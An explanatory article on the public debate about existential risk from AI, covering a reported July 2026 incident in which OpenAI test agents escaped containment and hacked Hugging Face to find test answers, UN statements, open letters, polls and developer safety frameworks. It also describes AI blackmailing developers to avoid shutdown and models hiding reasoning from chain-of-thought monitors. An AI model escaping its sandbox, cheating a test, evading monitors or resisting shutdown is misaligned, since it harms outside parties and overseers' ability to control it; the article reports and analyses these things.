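# Who shapes the public debate on existential risk from advanced AI

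## What existential risk from AI means and how public statements about it differ

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Until 2023, mostly philosophers and a fairly small group of computer scientists discussed the subject. Since then, company heads, ministers, research institutes and United Nations officials have taken public positions on it. Some call for urgent action, others consider the subject a distraction from harms that AI already causes, and many speak of "safety" without saying which risks they mean. They disagree partly about evidence and partly about words, because speakers often use "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" interchangeably.

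Extinction, the narrowest term, means that everybody dies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had this in mind when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The New Indian Express's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported that a colleague who remained at the company estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The short statement that researchers and company heads signed in 2023 used the word "extinction".

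Existential risk covers both extinction and outcomes that people survive but from which humanity never recovers. For example, if a government or company used AI to gain permanent control of the rest of the world, the outcome would count even if billions of people lived on, some of them comfortably, because the loss would be drastic and irreversible.

Catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that may fall far short of human extinction. Legislators like the term because they can define it with numerical thresholds. In California and New York, large AI companies must disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Fifty deaths would be a disaster for a city but would not threaten the survival of the species. So a politician can vote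 for a law on catastrophic risk without conceding anything about extinction, even if they find talk of it far-fetched.

### Three routes to disaster

People who warn of such outcomes usually have in mind misuse, loss of control or concentration of power, and often more than one of these.

Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI. The standard example is a group that uses a model to make a biological weapon because it lacks the skill to engineer a dangerous virus itself. An open letter of September 2025 listed engineered pandemics among the dangers, and its signatories asked governments for "red lines". The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) describes these as international bans on uses of AI that are too risky under any circumstances, such as giving an AI system command of nuclear weapons.

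Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The usual argument is that developers cannot perfectly specify the goals they train a system to achieve, so a capable enough system will find ways to reach them that the developers did not foresee and would not have allowed. Almost any goal also gives the system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. This is a nuisance in weak systems, but the worry is about systems that are better than people at the relevant skills, including getting round safeguards.

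Concentration of power is the danger that AI gives one company, state or small group lasting dominance over others. The AI may work exactly as its owners intend, since the danger comes from what the owners do with it.

The three dangers call for different remedies, which can conflict. Restricting the most capable models to a few well-guarded organizations makes misuse harder, but it also gives those organizations the advantage that people worried about concentrated power want to prevent. Giving everyone access spreads that advantage more widely but makes misuse easier. The danger a speaker chooses to emphasize therefore largely determines whom they hold responsible and what they propose. Below, "framing" means this choice of danger, culprit and remedy.

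Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next. If each round is shorter than the last, capabilities could rise faster than people can test them, write laws about them or even notice a fault. The end point that worries people most is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A fast enough loop would make loss of control more likely, because mistakes would compound before anyone had corrected them. It could also turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival can close, so people who care mainly about power worry about it too. People disagree about how fast such a loop would run, and much in the debate depends on its speed.

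### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

For years, researchers argued about loss of control or staged it in experiments. In the summer of 2026, an example emerged that nearly every later speaker refers to, by name or indirectly.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions on a computer by itself instead of only answering questions. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was and had reported the matter to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had reduced some of its models' usual restraints to test how well they could attack computer systems. The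 models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that the answers to the test might be there. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

Hugging Face and OpenAI thus agree on the main facts, and outsiders have examined part of them. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI's premises, unpaid, examining what the agents had done. According to Redwood Research, their inquiry mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI itself is the main source on what went wrong inside the company, and its technical report of 26 August was unflattering.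 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. A month earlier, another team had seen agents going online without permission. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

The facts of the incident are more settled than what they prove. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told Booth that it was a wake-up call about losing control of powerful AI. He asked what developers should expect of much stronger models if they cannot contain this one. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, objected to calling the agent "rogue". He told Stokel-Walker, in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), that it did what OpenAI had asked of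 it, and did so by cheating. His objection is a good one against any suggestion of malice or rebellion. It is weaker against the loss-of-control argument, which never required malice and predicts roughly this behaviour, in which a system pursues the goal it was given by means its makers had ruled out. The limited scale of the harm is a better reason for caution. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with the models it offers to the public. People also regained control. The case is strong evidence that a leading developer failed to contain its models, but only indirect evidence about the end of humanity.

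OpenAI and Hugging Face drew different lessons from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI treated it as a security problem, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promising stronger containment and monitoring. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, took it as proof that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI. On 23 July two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example of why large developers must be able to shut their models down. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft bill is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside had heard of the break-in, so the remedy was drafted before its sponsors had this example. The bill's reporting duty would also cover only events outside structured testing,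 and the break-in began inside a test.

### Who speaks, and what to ask

Four kinds of actor take part in this debate, with very different powers. Developers publish rules for their own conduct, test results, essays and incident reports. They also control the models, so they can change their own practices directly. Governments legislate, investigate and sign agreements with companies or each other. Alabama's attorney general, for instance, sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident. Research institutes and campaign groups cannot compel anyone, but they collect signatures, do research and examine models when developers let them. International forums, from the UN to the AI summits, bring states together and can produce a common text, which usually binds those states only as far as they choose. The same statement about existential risk carries different weight depending on which of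 these actors makes it, since a developer, for example, is describing its own product.

Five questions help to compare what they say.

1. Which danger does the speaker name, and does the speaker mention extinction?
2. What does the speaker ask for?
3. Whom does the statement bind?
4. Who checks?
5. Who is absent, and who objects?

Whether a public statement changes anything depends more on who has to comply and who checks than on the danger it describes or the action it demands. Listeners tend to focus on the danger and the demand because these make the headlines. The Hugging Face case shows how limited the checking can be. The outside examiners had access because OpenAI let them in, and, as Booth notes, no law had required the company to disclose the incident.

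### Volker Türk at the Human Rights Council

A speech by Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, shows how the questions work. On 7 September 2026 he opened a session of the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states in Geneva. He spoke for about half an hour, chiefly about wars and repression, but his few minutes on AI were reported around the world. Agence France-Presse, in a story published by New Vision as *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026), began by quoting him as warning of an "existential threat to humanity". His words were slightly different. In *HRC63* (2026), the UN's recording and transcript, he said that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", and he introduced this as a concern of "industry insiders" that he shared. "Threat" suggests something already on its way, whereas Türk was describing a possibility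 on the insiders' authority.

Volker Turk, the UN rights chief, warned of AI that escapes its testing environment and AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Both are forms of loss of control. The escape looks like an allusion to a real incident involving Hugging Face, and Gizmodo traces the blackmail to experimental research that Anthropic published in 2025. Turk also complained that a "handful of men" held almost unlimited power over AI, which is concentration of power. He did not mention extinction or explain how any of this would lead to an existential outcome. On that point, a spokeswoman for his office cited disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, as Emma Farge of Reuters reports in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. Such disruption might well be catastrophic, but it would be existential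 in the strict sense only if the damage were also drastic and permanent, which the spokeswoman did not claim.

A week later Türk used "existential" even more loosely, writing in an open letter to states and AI developers of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". Here the word can hardly mean more than "very grave". His other statements suggest that he is more consistently concerned with who holds power. In February, at the AI summit in New Delhi, he named inequity, bias and discrimination as the main human rights risks. In Sharma's interview with him, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (2026), he hoped for a future in which a few North American companies no longer hold the power. He did compare AI to Frankenstein's monster, which its maker no longer controls, but his example was hate speech on social media in Myanmar. By November he had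 returned to the subject of power, calling the way AI is run "medieval", as Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026) reported. He spoke of existential risk between these statements, after the summer's incidents, and added it to an argument he was already making.

He wanted "cast iron guarantees" for the safety and security of AI, independent verification, closer collaboration on security within the industry, and agreement on red lines among the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains. He gave few details and did not say what the red lines should be. The letter of 14 September was more specific. According to Global Issues, he asked host countries to verify what AI systems can do and to require companies to report serious incidents and examine the effects of their work on human rights. He wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient".

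None of this is binding. A High Commissioner can report, criticise and write letters, and the council he was addressing cannot make law for its members or for companies. Türk also did not say who should do the verifying. He welcomed the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for states and others, but neither is an inspection body. Other human rights advocates want much the same and are similarly unclear about who would do the verifying. *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, names accidents, malicious use and loss of control as sources of large-scale harm and asks for mandatory disclosure of incidents and verification by independent third parties.

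The most important absentee was the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Farge notes that the US administration disengaged from the council in 2025, accusing it of bias against Israel, and that the United States and Russia both opposed Türk's second term in July 2026. His appeal to the countries that host AI was therefore aimed mainly at a government that no longer took part in the council where he made it. Five days after the speech, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that developers should pace their work so that safeguards can catch up, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI expressed agreement. Türk welcomed the proposal but told governments that they must still regulate.

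## Open letters from researchers and campaign institutes

Volker Türk attributed his warning to "industry insiders". By September 2026 those insiders had been warning in public for more than three years, mostly through open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asked for a pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed all three texts, but the request changed each time, and so did the list of people willing to sign.

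### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its open letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reproduced the central demand a few days later, that all AI labs immediately stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter made a narrow request for a pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research could continue, that products already on the market could stay there, and that only a handful of companies could train such models anyway. Some people objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied, without proposing a figure, that a pause could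 apply above some threshold of training computation, because most researchers accept computation as a good proxy for a model's power.

The pause was to last at least six months. Companies were supposed to use the time to agree on safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, but they did not have to demonstrate anything in particular before resuming training. The institute believed that the companies would like a pause and kept going only because they feared their rivals would not stop. It took as its precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA drew up rules for continuing them. Most of those biologists worked in universities, however, and had no investors expecting them to beat their rivals.

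By 31 March, according to the institute, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio, Russell and the heads of several campaign groups had advised on the text, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned release and somebody added people who had never agreed to sign.

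Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who could have carried out the request, did not sign the letter. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, which was fair, since it gave no threshold. Musk signed it and founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he wanted an indefinite halt and thought a six-month pause understated the problem.

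No company paused. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, acknowledged in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He put the number of signatures after one year at more than 30,000 and pointed to what governments had done since: President Biden's executive order on AI, the first international AI safety summit and the European Union's AI Act. The letter may well have added urgency, but it cannot explain the AI Act, the most substantial of the three, because the European Commission had already proposed it in 2021.

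Six months after asking companies to stop, the Future of Life Institute turned to governments, asking them to register large accumulations of computing power, audit powerful systems and require a licence to deploy them. Its 2026 demands build on this list.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The statement does not call for anyone to start or stop doing anything specific.

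More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. This time the signatories included the heads of the leading companies. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, three winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), several authors of standard textbooks, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Ted Lieu, the congressman who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act three years later, also signed. So did Bill Gates, who had declined to sign the pause letter because he did not believe that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. The center verified signatories by email or personal contact.

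The center noted that Meta's leaders did not sign. Musk did not sign either, and nobody gave a reason. Commenters on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the text, wondered whether the organisers had avoided him because they thought he was too controversial.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* names no remedy because any remedy would have put off some signatories. Altman and Amodei were building the systems in question, while other signatories wanted them to stop, and no policy would have suited everyone. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the text was short in order to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. The preamble gives a second reason. Experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the center wanted to "open up discussion" and create common knowledge of how many people shared that concern.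 Common knowledge requires each person to know that the others share the concern, and that the others know this in turn. Without it, a researcher who worries about extinction but expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet, even if the colleagues worry too.

The obvious objection is that a sentence is empty if nobody has to act on it. Goudarzi (2023) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami, over which people have little control, and that its makers could slow or stop its development if it worries them so much. Others suspected a commercial motive, since large companies can bear heavy regulation more easily than new competitors can. Critics also argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes.

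The organisers' reply explains why the text is short, and it is a good answer where the professors are concerned. They had no power to slow development and no product to protect, and a public signature was much of what they could offer. The reply does not answer Goudarzi's point about the company heads, who could have said what they would do differently and did not. The short text also weakened the agreement that the center wanted to show. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, explained after signing that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had paid little attention to the word "extinction". The list is therefore weaker evidence of what experts believe about extinction than its length suggests.

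In the press release, Hendrycks went further than the statement. He asked for guardrails and new institutions before the danger becomes acute, and for the same level of international effort that went into avoiding nuclear war. He also listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks. This is broadly the position of the Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy and trains new people for the field. The center did not use the statement to call for a halt. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. He hosted the first AI safety summit that November. The statement succeeded in creating common knowledge, and campaigners still quote it to show that the heads of the leading companies once signed a statement containing the word "extinction".

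### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It is nearly as short as the one-sentence statement of 2023, but it adds a demand for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition is to stay in place until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

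A copy of the *Statement on Superintelligence* preserves an introductory paragraph listing the signatories' concerns, which range from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to national security risks and possible human extinction. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to March 2026, uses a looser definition, under which AI need only outperform all humans on "most" cognitive tasks. The difference would matter a great deal to a regulator, because a company could build AI that meets the looser definition long before it builds AI that meets the stricter one.

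More than 700 people had signed when the statement came out, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 by that evening, and its list of open letters showed 134,015 in June 2026. Most of these are members of the public, so the total measures the campaign's reach more than expert opinion. The first few hundred signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, the former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed. Together they formed a political coalition, whereas the pause letter had drawn mainly on technology and academia.

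Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not among the launch signatories, although all three had signed the sentence about extinction. The heads of the leading companies were willing to say that AI might wipe out humanity, but not to support either of the texts that would have stopped part of their work.

Those who signed did not agree on what they were asking for. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a "moratorium". The wording allows all of these readings, since the prohibition would amount to Russell's safety requirement if scientists agreed on a safe method next year, but to a permanent ban if they never agreed.

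Nobody has the job of deciding when the conditions are met. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, how small the remaining risk would have to be, or whose public counts. One signatory, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), wanted the risk of everyone dying to be very low, far lower than now but not zero. Others might accept more or less risk. This vagueness does little harm in a petition, and it made the coalition possible. A law would need an institution to make the judgement, and companies and governments that wanted to go ahead would put it under enormous pressure.

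No government has imposed such a prohibition. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, September 2026) reported strong support for the bill in a poll.

### What Americans told the pollsters

Since public support is one of the two conditions, the Future of Life Institute released a poll with the statement. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the population. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

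Few people have a settled opinion on superintelligence, so the pollster first described "Superhuman AI," which it defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The description ended with a balanced line about supporters who expect enormous benefits and critics who warn of extreme risks, but just before that, respondents read that many AI researchers expect a rapid transition to Superhuman AI, possibly within months or even weeks, once AI reaches the level of human experts. Many researchers do believe this, but the pollster did not mention those who disagree.

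After reading the description, 30 per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent said nobody should do so until it is proven safe and controllable, a total of 64 per cent. Another 16 per cent were content for companies to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Asked about advanced AI in general, 73 per cent supported slow and heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Respondents could support more than one approach, so these last two figures overlap.

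Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the poll by saying that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He reached that figure by counting everyone as an opponent of the race except the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. The 95 per cent therefore includes people who would leave development to ordinary business, people with mixed views and people who were not sure. The relevant figure for the statement is 64 per cent, which is already high.

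Among people who scored well on a quiz about what current AI can do, 72 per cent opposed superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored badly. But 52 per cent of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group the pollster singled out.

Quinnipiac University, which has no campaign of its own on AI, polled Americans a year later, after the summer's incidents. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a YouGov poll of March 2025, 37 per cent worried that AI could end the human race, but the questions differ, so the rise in fear could be much smaller than the apparent doubling.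 Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others (misuse) than about AI itself threatening humans (loss of control).

Other polls from 2026 suggest that Americans want AI controlled but not necessarily stopped. An AP-NORC survey found that 64 per cent think AI is developing too fast and eight in ten want humans to keep control of it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that most of the 1,007 likely voters polled chose safety measures over a ban or almost no rules.

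These results are more consistent with the 2025 poll than they may seem. Only 30 per cent in that poll rejected superhuman AI permanently, and the majority against it depended on people who would accept it once it was proved safe. Support for waiting until it is safe is broad and fairly stable, but support for an outright ban depends heavily on whether pollsters offer a milder option.

### The argument for stopping altogether

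The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, is the most pessimistic of the three organisations. Its researchers expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. In *The Problem* (2024), the institute writes that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's technical understanding or methods. Better methods could in principle change the outcome, but the institute does not expect them to arrive in time. It would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI took two decades.

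The argument has five steps, four about the danger and one about the response.

The institute's first claim is that AI will not stop at the human level. In Go, computers went within a year from never having beaten the weakest professional to never losing to the strongest. The institute also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. AI that can improve its own design would widen the gap. Go is a favourable example because it has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can practise against itself without limit. Much of science and politics lacks such rules and clear winners. The hardware argument does not depend on games, though, and it is hard to see why human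 ability in particular should be a ceiling.

The institute also holds that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals. This does not require consciousness or desires. A system that can finish a long, difficult project has to keep steering towards the result when something gets in the way, and developers want such systems because they are useful.

The third step is that the goals would very likely be the wrong ones. Developers adjust an enormous quantity of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line. They cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in new situations. Many different goals are compatible with good behaviour in training, and only some of them are the ones the developers intended.

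Fourth, building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. A system that resists being switched off so it can achieve its goal has the same reason to gather resources and prevent interference, and one far more capable than humanity could succeed. People would then die because they were in the way or because the system took the resources they need to live for its own use.

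The break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to the second and third steps but provides little evidence about the fourth, because those agents were far too weak to resist when people intervened.

An argument of this kind depends on every step being true. If someone gives each of the first four an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, they would need to be more than 97 per cent sure of each step. The institute's researchers are evidently about that confident, and many of their colleagues are not. The institute quotes Hinton, who said that a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and who said on another occasion that he put the existential threat above 50 per cent. These figures are judgements, but even a 10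 per cent risk of a crash is more than most people would accept when boarding an aircraft, so a government can take the argument seriously without sharing the institute's confidence.

The fifth step in the argument is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still avert the catastrophe. For the institute, this means stopping the development of superintelligence worldwide. Its researchers have drafted an international agreement that would put the prohibition of October 2025 into practice, and they think it might have to last for decades. In their view, a national ban would not be enough, because a superintelligence built in any country would endanger people in all of them. The agreement would require the United States and China to agree to its terms and inspect each other's compliance for a very long time.

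### The Future of Life Institute's wider coalition

The Future of Life Institute has moved towards ordinary politics. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, and it regularly grades AI companies on their safety practices. In March it published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The institute had convened the participants, who ranged from the Progressive Democrats of America to the Congress of Christian Leaders and included the American Federation of Teachers. They completed the text in New Orleans between 26 and 28 January (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

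It has 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the protection of human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of companies. One repeats the prohibition on superintelligence with both of its conditions. Another rules out AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Most of the rest concern issues already in the news, such as monopolies, privacy, the labelling of AI-generated content and chatbots that exploit children.

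The declaration does not use the word "extinction". The closest it comes to existential risk is its principle against "societal lock-in", that AI must not irreversibly limit humanity's control over its own future. This is close to the strict definition of existential risk, but its wording allows a trade unionist or a pastor to sign without taking a position on whether AI will cause human extinction.

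By 5 December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Bengio, Bannon and Rice are again among the signatories. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, also signed, which is surprising because the declaration would prohibit superintelligence for now. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, was more guarded. In its own supplement, it supported the "spirit" of the principles and added demands for collective bargaining and for workers to have a say in how companies develop and use AI. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

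The declaration came with another poll, in which the institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. Sixty-nine per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and 80 per cent preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, to fast and lightly regulated AI. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. The 80 per cent is less impressive than it looks because someone who wanted moderate oversight and reasonable speed had no statement to choose.

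After the summer's incidents the institute became more specific. On 24 September 2026, in a week when world leaders were discussing AI at the UN General Assembly, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to adopt four measures immediately:

- a licensing system under which companies must guarantee, before they develop a system and again before they release it, that it is controllable and safe;
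- legal liability for AI companies, with criminal penalties for executives when a system does serious damage;
- a halt to work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement;
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

In 2023 the institute had asked companies to restrain themselves. Now it wanted states to compel them. Aguirre argued that the companies had lost control of their products and could not be trusted to regulate themselves. The fourth measure, exclusion from the market, is the one that most countries could use. Few states have a leading AI developer to license or prosecute, but all have a market, and a large enough group could make exclusion expensive for companies. A small country acting alone would mainly deprive its own citizens of the products.

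Licensing before development is the most demanding item, since companies would have to guarantee that a system is controllable before it exists. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right that nobody knows how to do that, an honest regulator would refuse every application for a superintelligent system, and licensing would have the same effect as the prohibition of 2025. The halt to recursive self-improvement is hard to define, because programmers use AI for routine work and Aguirre did not say where ordinary assistance ends and self-improvement begins. Four days later Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, asked for pressure on companies to "limit" the use of recursive self-improvement. A limit is easier to reconcile with current practice than a halt, but it leaves open how much recursive self-improvement the institute would tolerate.

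## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers say and commit to

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Their commitments to address that risk are mostly in documents their own companies write. The most important of these are safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

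In most frameworks, the developer picks a capability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold above which it considers a model dangerous. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards before releasing it or, at the highest levels, before developing it further. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine companies had such thresholds in the summer of 2025, and xAI and Magic relied far more than most on numerical benchmark scores. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

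### OpenAI's chief scientist on losing control

OpenAI's fullest recent account of the danger is *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 6 September. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He calls for "extreme caution" and worries that nobody is prepared.

Pachocki's main concern is that training does not reliably carry over to new situations. Developers reward a model for behaving well in the cases they think of, but the model later meets cases they did not foresee. He gives the example of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned elsewhere. The main alternative is to train a model on text that shows good conduct. Pachocki says that later training on very hard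 goals can undermine this by teaching the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to support whatever achieves the goal.

OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting. It avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning in training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

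This is close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's argument that developers cannot tell what goals a model has acquired, but Pachocki disagrees with the institute about what to do. He thinks people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend against other AI, and calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he rejects racing ahead at all costs. He wants governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce safety requirements, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until that happens. In his view, "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

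He warns of rogue agents, engineered pathogens and extreme concentration of power, but never mentions extinction. He wants humans to remain in control of the future. Permanently losing that control would be existential in the strict sense, though he doesn't say so.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold for catastrophic risk is much higher than the 50 deaths or injuries in the American state laws, but far below extinction.

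OpenAI tracks three capabilities most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a novel pathogen. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the higher standard.

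For self-improvement, the Critical threshold is either a superhuman AI research scientist or AI that, for several months, produces a full model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's first stated priority is to build an automated AI researcher, so the company is working towards something close to its own condition for halting.

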